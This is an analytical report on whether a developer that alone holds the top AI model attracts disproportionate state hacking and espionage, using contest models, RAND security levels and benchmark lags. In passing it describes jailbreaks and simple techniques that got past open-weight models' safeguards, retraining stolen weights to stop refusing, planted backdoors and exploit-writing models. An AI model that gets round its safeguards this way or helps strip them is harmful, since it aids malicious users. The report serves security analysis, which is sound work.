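# Does a sole frontier AI leader attract disproportionate state hacking and espionage?

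## The claim and the terms it needs

Foreign intelligence services try to steal from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, by hacking, recruiting staff and other covert means. According to one argument in AI policy, hostile states will concentrate on a single developer if it has a model that nobody else can match, and its security will have to keep up with a growing attack budget. That developer would be a less valuable target if several others had similar models.

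The research group Forethought made a version of this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), a rough research note on whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks). Forethought expected one merged project to be harder to steal from than several separate ones, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and closer help from the US government. But it also thought a merged project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones, leaving less time to build defences. It could not tell which effect would be larger. The note contains reasoning but no data. A merged project also differs from a company that has pulled ahead, because a merger removes the Western rivals, while a leading company may have competitors a few months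 behind it.

The argument bundles three statements, and each can be true or false on its own:

- The effort claim: being the only holder of a top model raises the effort that states spend on a developer.
- The security claim: because of that extra effort, the developer's defences must improve faster than the attackers' budget grows.
- The near-peer claim: where several developers hold similar models, no single theft gives a state a decisive edge.

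The effort claim could hold while the security claim causes little trouble, if a developer that leads alone can also afford much better protection. There is some reason to expect this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the security researcher Sella Nevo points out that companies hold back on security because spending heavily on it would lose them ground to competitors that do not. A company with a comfortable lead has less to fear from the expense. Nevo's other explanation for weak security, that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state compromises its systems, applies to a lone leader as much as to any other company. The near-peer claim could fail even if the other two hold, because three developers with equal models are three places from which to steal the same thing.

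### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them over massive amounts of data until the model performs well, so the weights contain what the model has learned. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a copy of them is enough to run the model. Producing the weights takes computing power, data and expertise; the reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that and needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words at the time. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief can perhaps work it out from them. The stolen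 copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Nobody has a reason to steal an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A spy might also go after algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a technique that makes a finished model reason better or run more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them, drawing on 20 experts. According to the paper, stolen weights give a thief a capability to use at once, while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models from one generation to the next, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to act on it.

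Insights are also harder to guard, because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates that a spy could get a useful share of a developer's latest secrets by taking about 1 kilobyte a month. To get the weights of a frontier model, the spy would have to take 2 terabytes, about two billion times as much.

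An insight's most important property for the argument about sole leaders is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life, or how long it gives an advantage. This can range from weeks to years, depending partly on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Shelf lives are probably shorter where several developers work at the same level, since the others may already have what one of them has found, or may soon find it. If so, a secret stolen from one of several near-peers gives the thief a shorter advantage than a secret that only one developer could have found.

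Spies also want information other than weights and methods. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that developers working with government agencies increasingly handle classified information. These developers' plans would also interest any rival state. Tests of unreleased models can also produce findings worth knowing early. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. A foreign service with a source inside either company might have learned of the weaknesses well before the public did, and in this case it would have made little difference which company it had penetrated.

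A state may also want to damage a rival's AI work. Nevo lists malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and gives the example of a state that plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) during peacetime to exploit in a war. In Dean's scenario, fear of American sabotage is the main reason China tightens security around its own AI effort. The number of developers matters more for sabotage than for copying, because one successful theft is enough whether the rival country has one leader or three near-peers. Sabotaging a sole leader sets back all of that country's frontier work, whereas sabotaging one of three near-peers leaves two others at work.

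### Leaders, near-peers and leads

A sole leader is a developer whose best model no other developer can match. Near-peers are developers whose best models are so close that one could substitute for another. A lead is the time, in months, that a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability without stealing it. A developer therefore has a different lead over each follower. The argument about sole leaders tends to treat two of these as one: the lead over the nearest competitor, which determines whether a developer is a sole leader, and the lead over the would-be thief, which determines how much time a theft would save.

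If a state's own developers are eight months behind the frontier, stealing a leading model saves the state eight months, whether one foreign company leads or three are tied for the lead. The number of leaders does affect how many targets the state can try and whether, after a theft, one or three other companies have a model as advanced as the one it stole.

The added value of theft is what a stolen model gives the thief beyond the best model it could use without stealing. That alternative might be its own model, an open-weight model, or a model made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities without obtaining its weights. The number of leaders may affect this value indirectly. Forethought argues that competition pushes developers to sell better products sooner and to more people, and that a single project would lack this incentive. If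 a sole leader kept its best model to itself, a foreign state would have less to buy or distil from, and theft would add more.

As of December 2026, no developer is visibly the sole leader. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have frontier models, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in hacking ability. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A state planning a theft will act on what it believes a developer has in-house, and a company could be the sole leader for months before anyone outside could show it.

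### Measuring the effort

Intrusion effort means the money, staff, time and rare tools that a state uses to hack a target, recruit insiders there or physically get in. RAND counted 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-in, and judged that eight are probably feasible only for states or similarly capable attackers. States already use several routes against American AI. *AI Security Priorities* mentions recruiting insiders and submitting deceptive applications for remote jobs.

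"Disproportionate" has two senses, and evidence for the weaker sense is not evidence for the stricter one. In the weaker sense, a sole leader attracts more hacking and espionage effort than it would if other developers had equally capable models. In the stricter sense, that effort grows faster than the model's value to the states trying to steal it. Suppose a model is worth twice as much to a foreign state when only one developer has it. If the state then spends 50% more on stealing it, the effort is disproportionate only in the weaker sense. If it spends five times as much, the effort is disproportionate in both senses.

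RAND's report also sorts operations by effort into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it.

| Class | Kind of operation | People | Duration | Budget (up to) | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
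| OC3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders | About 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence services | About 100 | One year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The insiders in OC3 have far less money and expertise than the criminal groups in the same category, but they start with access. Each budget covers one specific operation and leaves out what a state already has, such as stockpiled software flaws, access to communications networks and legal cover, so a state's advantage over a criminal group is larger than the difference in budgets. The scale also doesn't account for the number of attempts. If several OC4 operations target one developer, perhaps run by different states, the chance that at least one succeeds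 is higher than the chance for any single operation.

The maximum budget for an operation grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they give the highest priority. Most states cannot mount an OC5 operation. For those that can, moving a target from OC4 to OC5 is a question of priority. The effort claim is that when a developer becomes the sole leader, these states move it from their long list of routine targets to their short list of OC5 targets.

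If that is right, a modest rise in a model's value could bring a very large rise in effort, which would be disproportionate in the strict sense. But RAND describes its classes as thresholds on a continuum, so a state could spend an amount between them, such as $50 million. A developer and its near-peers may also be on the short list already, because a foreign government ranks frontier AI as a whole among its top priorities, in which case pulling ahead would change little.

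The scale also makes the security claim more precise. RAND expects a system at SL4 to stop most standard state operations. It writes only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to reach for the time being. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

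In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the reviews rate both companies at or just below SL3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that they rate them below SL3. On either account, routine state operations already outmatch the defences of two developers that are not sole leaders. A move to OC5 would widen this existing gap, and could do so quickly, because a government can reorder its targets much faster than the roughly five years RAND thought the missing defences might take to develop and deploy.

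Nearly all the evidence on these claims is indirect. Economic models of contests predict how an attacker's effort should respond to the size of a prize, and benchmark comparisons measure the size of developers' leads. Historical cases include technologies that one country or firm held alone and others that close rivals shared. Other evidence comes from statistics on espionage targets, records of attempts against AI developers, assessments of those developers' security, and expert forecasts. No study appears to have measured the effect itself, which would require comparing attacks on a developer while it led alone with attacks on the same developer, or a similar one, while others had equally capable models.

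The public evidence for such a comparison is poor. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025.

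## How the size of the prize shapes an attacker's effort

Without direct measurements, the claim about attackers' effort rests on reasoning about what a theft is worth to a state and the resources it takes. Forethought's note on a single Western project argues that a merger would leave an attacker fewer security systems to try, but that other openings grow with the number of people and buildings. If the merged project became much bigger than the companies it replaced, it could have more openings than they had together. The discussion beneath the note gives the example of three companies with 100 employees each becoming a government project with 1,000.

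Forethought argues that better security would shut out many weaker states and criminal groups, but that China is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive, because it is racing the US. A merger is therefore more likely to stop weights from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them. Forethought also thinks good security is possible without a merger. One Forethought author expected that the US government could give two to five separate projects SL4 protection, and perhaps SL5.

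The note does not explain why a single project would be more tempting, and one commenter doubted that it would be. The commenter argued that weights of a given capability are worth the same to a thief whoever trained them, and that a centralised project would guard them better, so centralisation should make theft less likely. On this view, a merged project would seem a bigger prize only because it had more resources and reached each level of capability sooner.

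Rose Hadshar, who wrote the note with Tom Davidson, accepted part of this. She had argued partly that more resources would produce better models, which would create a stronger incentive to steal them. But she also thought that if the US government put everything behind one project, China would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered above all else and that the US meant to dominate. China would then probably invest more in theft, even if the model was no better than one a private company could have built. Hadshar said she had not resolved the question. The commenter found this kind of argument plausible but noted that it did not rest on China's rational self-interest, and Forethought changed "incentive" to "motivation" in the note.

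A company that pulls ahead on its own sends no such signal about its government's intentions. A foreign state would see only a very capable model, so the commenter's objection would apply in full.

Another commenter on Forethought's note used made-up numbers to compare one target with several. A hacker might have a 50% chance of success against one centralised project. Against three separate companies, the hacker would have to divide its resources and might have only a 33% chance against each, but a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The result depends on how far the effort against each company falls when there are three, which a simple model can work out.

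### One thief and one developer

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, as in lawsuits, lobbying and wars. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the standard models. In the simplest one, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a party that spends $3 million against $1 million wins 75% of the time. This formula is convenient because more spending always helps and the odds are the same whether one counts in dollars or cents. But it is a modeling convention rather than a measured fact about hacking, and Corchón lists other formulas in which only the difference in spending matters. Iliaev, Oren and Segev apply the idea to computer security in *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments*, which studies an attacker and a defender who divide their resources among several information assets.

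The model that follows is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer spends d on defence. A state sees this and chooses how much to spend on an attack, a. The prize, M, is the added value of theft, not the model's full value. (Sales revenue is probably a small part of M. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI with a stolen copy.) All three amounts are in the same unit, say millions of dollars. The theft succeeds with probability

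p = a/(a + d)

and the state's expected gain is M × a/(a + d) − a. Each extra million spent on the attack adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The state stops when the next million would add exactly one million to the expected prize, which happens when Md/(a + d)² = 1. Solving this for a gives the state's best spending, and putting that into the first formula gives its chance of success:

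a = √(Md) − d

p = 1 − √(d/M)

If the prize is no bigger than the defence budget, the attacking state spends nothing. With a defence budget of 100 and a prize of 150, it spends 22 and has an 18% chance of success. If the prize is 400, it spends 100 and has a 50% chance. The larger prize is 2.7 times the smaller one, but the state spends 4.5 times as much to win it, so in this example the effort is disproportionate even in the strict sense.

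An attacker's effort grows faster than the prize only while the theft is more likely to fail than to succeed. If p is the thief's chance of success, a 1% rise in the prize raises effort by 1/(2p) percent. That is 5% when the chance is 10%, 1% when it is 50%, and about 0.6% when it is 80%. A state facing a well-protected developer is close to not trying at all, so a slightly better prize can multiply a small budget. Where defences are weak, the state is already likely to succeed and gains little by spending more.

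If routine state operations already outmatch the defences of today's AI developers, an attacker's chance of success may be above one half. On this model, a larger prize would then raise the attacker's effort less than proportionally. This is little reassurance, because it follows from the theft already being likely to succeed.

The security claim, that defences must improve faster than the attacker's budget, also needs qualifying. To hold the thief's chance at a fixed p, the developer needs

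d = M(1 − p)²

If the prize M doubles, the defence budget must also double to hold the attacker's chance of success, p, constant. The attacker's spending, Mp(1 − p), doubles too, so defence only has to grow at the same rate as attack. However, the defender must spend nine times as much as the attacker to hold the chance at 10%, so a prize of 400 calls for a defence of 324 against an attack of 36. Holding it at 1% takes 99 times the attacker's spending.

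Better defence also doesn't always mean fewer attacks. If the prize is worth 400, the state spends 75 on attacking when the defender spends 25, and 100 when the defender spends 100. Beyond that level, more protection discourages the state, which spends 75 against a defence of 225 and nothing against a defence of 400. Whatever the prize is worth, the state's effort peaks when the defence budget is a quarter of that value. Its chance of success falls with each increase in defence, from 75% to 50% to 25% to zero, so a rise in attacks after a security upgrade is not evidence that the upgrade failed. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which both sides invest in AI and the attacker's AI wears down the protection that the defender's AI provides. The attacker gains more from investing when there is more protection to wear down.

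Suppose now that the developer's budget is not fixed, and that it chooses the budget that minimises the sum of its expected loss and its defence costs. If a theft would cost it L, it spends L²/(4M), and the thief's chance of success is 1 − L/(2M), as long as L is less than twice M. If the developer loses as much as the thief gains (L = M), the chance is 50%. If it loses only a fifth as much, because most of the harm falls on other people, the chance is 90%. The developer would have to lose 1.8 times what the thief gains before it chose to spend enough to bring the chance down to 10%. This puts rough numbers on Nevo's point that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a state compromise. It also means that if a model becomes more valuable to a foreign state but the developer's own loss stays the same, the developer will spend less on defence, because the thief tries harder and each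 unit of defence spending reduces the chance of theft by less.

### Several developers with equal models

Now suppose that n near-peers each spend d on defence, and that the state needs only one copy. Stealing a second model adds nothing. If the state spends a against each developer, it comes away with nothing only if every attempt fails, and its expected gain is

M × [1 − (d/(a + d))ⁿ] − na

For a given total, an even spread gives the best chance of at least one success, and the best spending satisfies

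a + d = (Mdⁿ)^(1/(n+1))

With one developer this is the earlier formula. The table compares a sole leader with three near-peers, each of which spends 100 on defence.

| Who holds the top model | Prize (M) | Effort against each developer | Total effort | Chance of theft from each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole leader | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Sole leader | 150 | 22 | 22 | 18% | 18% |
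| Three near-peers | 400 | 41 | 124 | 29% | 65% |
| Three near-peers | 150 | 11 | 32 | 10% | 26% |

At a prize of 400, a sole leader draws about 2.4 times the effort that each near-peer draws. The effort claim therefore holds in its weaker sense, and it holds without any increase in the value of the model: the state simply has nowhere else to steal it. But the near-peer claim does badly. The state spends more in total when there are three places to try, and is more likely to end up with the model. (The total isn't always higher. At a prize of 1,600 the state spends 300 in either case, and above that it spends more on the sole leader. The chance of at least one theft is higher with three near-peers at any prize large enough to attract an attack.)

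A security chief at one of three near-peer AI developers would have reason to welcome the other two, but the government of the country where all three are based would not. The government must protect all three, while an attacker needs to breach only one. Clark and Konrad (2007) analysed this kind of contest in *Asymmetric Conflict*. They found that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if it has an advantage at each of them, and that the defender sometimes does best to give up without spending anything.

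The table gives each developer the same defence budget, which reasonably represents a company that pulls ahead of its competitors. A merged project, however, could combine the three companies' budgets. With a prize of 400 and a defence of 300, the state would spend 46 and have a 13% chance of success, compared with 65% against the three separate companies. The prize would have to grow sixfold, to 2,400, before the merged project was as likely to lose its model as the three companies were. Forethought could not tell whether better protection or stronger motivation would matter more. In this calculation, protection matters more unless the merger makes the AI model look several times more valuable to the state. A company that merely pulls ahead has no pooled budget, so doubling the prize is enough to raise its risk to 65%.

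### How far behind the thief is

Changing the size of the prize, M, affects total effort much more than changing the number of leaders. When M falls from 400 to 150, total effort falls by more than three quarters for a sole leader, and by about as much for three near-peers. M shrinks when the thief's own developers catch up, or when anyone publishes an open-weight model close to the frontier that the thief can download. A second or third American company catching up with the leader does not directly shrink M, because the thief is still as far behind as before. Two situations that both seem competitive can therefore be very different for security. If three American companies are tied and every foreign and open-weight model is far behind, the third row of the table applies. If one American company leads alone but an open-weight model is just behind it, the second row applies, and the leader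 draws 22 units of effort, about half of what each of the three tied companies draws.

The one direct way near-peers could lower M is by making a stolen model less rare. A state that steals from a sole leader becomes one of two holders of the best model, while a state that steals from one of three near-peers becomes one of four. If part of the model's value comes from its rarity, for example because it gives a military advantage over third countries, the prize is larger when there is one leader. This is probably the best argument that the number of leaders affects the prize itself. It is weaker for a state that mainly wants to stop trailing the US, since a copy from any of the leaders would do that.

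In practice, a sole leader will usually have a competitor not far behind. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of a state that wants to steal its model, the competitor is five months ahead, and each month is worth 50 to the state. The leader's model is then worth 400 and the competitor's 250. If both companies spend 100 on defence, the state does best by spending about 92 on attacking the leader and 14 on the competitor, so a competitor three months behind diverts very little effort from the leader. If the competitor spends only 25 on defence, the state shifts to about 58 on the leader and 38 on the competitor, because a slightly older model that is easy to steal is a reasonable substitute. A poorly defended competitor therefore draws more effort away from the leader, but also makes it more likely that the state steals at least one model.

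### How people behave in such contests

A laboratory experiment offers some evidence on whether people respond to prizes in this way. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, paired 96 undergraduates at Purdue University as attackers and defenders of four targets. The attacker won a prize by taking at least one target, the same kind of payoff the state faces in the model above. The defender won only by holding all four. Players chose their spending at the same time and lost whatever they spent. In half the treatments, the chance of taking a target equalled the attacker's share of the spending on it, and in the other half, whoever spent more on a target always won it.

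When the researchers doubled the attacker's prize from 40 to 80 tokens, attackers spent more and won more often, as the theory predicts. Defenders, whose prize stayed at 200 tokens, spent less. This is the same direction as in the model, where a developer with a fixed loss cuts its defence as the thief becomes keener. In the treatments based on shares of spending, the theory predicted that attackers' total spending would rise from about 13 tokens to about 21, which is less than double. In the experiment, both sides spent more than the theory predicted, as people usually do in contest experiments.

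When the odds depended on shares of spending, the best plan in theory was to attack all four targets equally. The students did this less than a quarter of the time, and more than half of the time they attacked at most one target. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that it feels natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough. If states did the same, one of three near-peers would face an effort of about 100, as a sole leader would, and the other two would be left alone, rather than all three facing 41 each. Having near-peers would then make a developer less likely to be chosen, but it would still have to prepare for an attack of the same size. Students playing for tokens are a poor stand-in for an intelligence service, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

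### Changing the assumptions

In the model, the state knows who has the best AI, but in practice it may not. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on role-playing games about competition in AI, notes that AI research has become much more secretive, so anyone with only public information probably has a limited or flawed picture. Forethought also writes in a footnote that how hard countries race depends on the lead they perceive rather than the actual lead.

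Uncertainty about which developer leads can greatly reduce a state's effort and its chance of success. Suppose one of three developers has a model worth 400 to the state, the other two have nothing it lacks, and the state cannot tell them apart. It does best to spend about 15 on each, for a total of 46, and has a 13% chance of getting the model. If it knew which developer led, it would spend 100 and have a 50% chance. Secrecy about who leads would therefore protect the leader about as well as tripling its defence budget. But the state would also find it worth spending up to 93 to identify the leader, nearly as much as it would then spend on the theft. The leader and its competitors should therefore all expect spies trying to find out what they have before anyone attempts a theft. Secrecy stops helping once the leader releases the model, or once a government announces that it has put its resources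 behind one project.

A second theft may also be worth something. Near-peers' models can differ in their strengths, and people who copy models through distillation seem to take different abilities from different developers. In the extreme case, each model is worth 400 whatever else the state has stolen, so the state spends 100 on each of the three developers and none of them benefits from having equals. Real cases probably lie between 41 and 100. Algorithmic insights are likely nearer the top of that range than weights, because a thief can combine methods from several companies.

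Leading companies are unlikely to be equally well defended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models several defenders who each guard one equally valuable target, and finds that the attacker chooses the least protected one. The contest model gives a similar result if the gap in protection is wide enough. If two of the three near-peers spend 100 on defence, the third spends 25, and the prize is worth 400, the state ignores the two stronger companies and spends 75 on the weak one, with a 75% chance of success. If all three companies spent 100, the state would spend 124 and its chance of success would be ten percentage points lower. The more leaders there are, the more likely it is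 that one of them is careless, and a successful theft from that company would end every leader's advantage over the thief.

The model also assumes that attacking one developer does nothing to help a state attack another. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes AI systems as exposed to attack through very large software and hardware supply chains. If several developers share a supplier, a flaw there could let a state into all of them. In the extreme case, everything the state builds to attack one near-peer works equally well against the other two, although each attempt still succeeds or fails independently. The state then spends 86 once, each developer faces the full 86, and the chance of at least one theft rises to 84%. This removes most of the advantage that the table shows for near-peers.

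Entry costs have the opposite effect. An attacker has some expenses before it has any chance of success, such as learning how a company works or placing a person inside it. *The Adversarial Discount* includes a fixed cost like this for an attacker that adopts AI. In the model above, an attack on a sole leader brings an expected profit of 100 if the prize is 400, but only 5 if the prize is 150. An entry cost of 20 would stop the attack on the smaller prize without reducing the attack on the larger one, so a gradual rise in a model's value could produce a sudden jump in effort. This is the closest that theory comes to the idea that states put a sole leader on a short list of top-priority targets. Entry costs also give a state a reason to behave like the students in the laboratory. If the prize is 400 and the state has to pay 25 for each of three near-peers it attacks, its best plan is to spend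 the full 100 on one of them.

Whether a bigger prize can increase an attacker's total effort depends on the state's budget. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models attackers and defenders with fixed budgets, where the attacker has to exploit only one vulnerability among many. With a fixed budget, a bigger prize can only redirect effort, not increase the total. If a state has 60 units for stealing AI models and no other use for them, a sole leader faces all 60 and three near-peers face 20 each. The chance of at least one theft is 38% with one leader and 42% with three, so the disadvantage of having several leaders nearly disappears. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025), each side divides a fixed stock of resources between conflict and production, so a bigger prize can increase the attacker's effort until it has put everything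 into conflict. Stealing AI models takes up a tiny part of a large state's resources, so its budget for this is probably flexible over a few years. Over a few months, effort may be limited by the number of skilled hackers and well-placed insiders, in which case extra effort against a new sole leader would have to come from other operations.

Finally, better defence may raise the prize. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that losing the race to AGI is not so bad for a rival that can easily steal the winner's weights, because it won't be without AGI for long. Better security makes the loss last longer, which the post concludes gives both sides more reason to race. Better security could also make a successful theft more valuable. For example, a developer might double its defence from 100 to 200. If the prize stays at 400, the state's chance of stealing the weights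 falls from 50% to 29%. If the better defence also raises the prize to 500, the chance falls only to 37%, and the state spends 116, more than it spent before the upgrade.

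## What a stolen model would be worth to a state

In the contest model, the size of the prize affected a state's total effort more than the number of leaders did, but the prize values were invented. What a state would actually gain from stealing a model depends on what it wants the model for and on the best model it could use without stealing. Banerjee lists several motives for theft, including using a model without its safeguards, selling it, publishing it, and getting it before release. He also argues that stolen weights add little if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier.

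### What a state could do with the weights

The best public evidence is about hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it thought the model was so good at both tasks that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure important software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Stealing Mythos Preview in April would have had a similar effect, and China could not have bought access instead.

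By the autumn, a state could download a model that did some of this work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

A stolen model is useful for the harder work that free models can't yet do. In July 2026, the British and US governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from Moonshot. They tested Kimi K3 and the best US models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The US models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network,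 Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with an average of 28.5 for the best US models. A state with only Kimi K3 would have gained a lot from stealing one of the American models that month.

A state could also use a stolen model for work that the developer's safeguards block. Banerjee mentions weapons development and mass surveillance, and notes that a thief can train the model to stop refusing. But open-weight models often refuse little already. Anthropic cites a US government test in which one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. (They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer,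 Z.ai.) So a state that wants a compliant model can already get one, and theft would add only whatever the stolen model can do better. That gain is probably small for surveillance, which consists mostly of running an adequate model on huge amounts of data. It may be larger for weapons research, but none of these tests measured that.

Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that speeds up AI research and that its developer is still using only internally. He gives the example of a future OpenAI model that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and might jump ahead. Without the theft, it would have only its own weaker model, because outsiders couldn't use OpenAI's.

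Selling the weights looks less promising. Banerjee thinks other states might pay more than $100 million, but he isn't sure the weights would be worth that much to them, and he expects only countries racing to build AGI to be interested. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because it would harm its diplomatic relations if the world learned of the theft. The developer could prove the theft by training the model in advance to respond to a secret passphrase. A state that mainly wanted to end a rival's lead might still accept that harm, but publishing the weights would also give the model to all its other competitors.

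### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured how far the alternatives to a stolen model lag behind the frontier, with results ranging from two to ten months.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first had the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew to 93 days in December because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

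The best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

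p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI fitted capability estimates to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, a model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, had about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

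DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a mathematics competition (97% against 100%) but was well behind on a private programming test (44% against 78%) and on hacking challenges (32% against 71%). *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to what a state would gain by stealing a model.

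*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, the British body that co-tested Kimi K3, put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, one of those two models, was about 6 months behind overall and 4 months behind in hacking. Barry's comparison put its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

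These lags apply best to states with no strong developers of their own, such as Russia, which without theft would have to rely on models anyone can download. China may be closer to the frontier than its open-weight models suggest, because its developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary, as Anthropic notes.

### Whether any developer has led alone

The clearest recent candidate for a sole leader is Anthropic in spring 2026, and only in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That figure measures Mythos Preview's distance from the trend, not Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead of the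 trend, sixteen days after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits.

Anthropic may not have had a lead in finding software flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the surge in flaws discovered that spring might be partly due to much higher spending on the search.

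By 23 June, an updated OpenAI model was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If those benchmarks are a fair measure, Anthropic was the sole leader for at most 11 weeks after the April release, plus the time it had the model before releasing it.

Its lead over China lasted longer. In mid-August, four months after the Mythos release, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. This is weak evidence that China had caught up, because Epoch AI had already found that the best models were close to the maximum score on CyberGym. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's combined hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165,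 so more than six months after Mythos Preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it.

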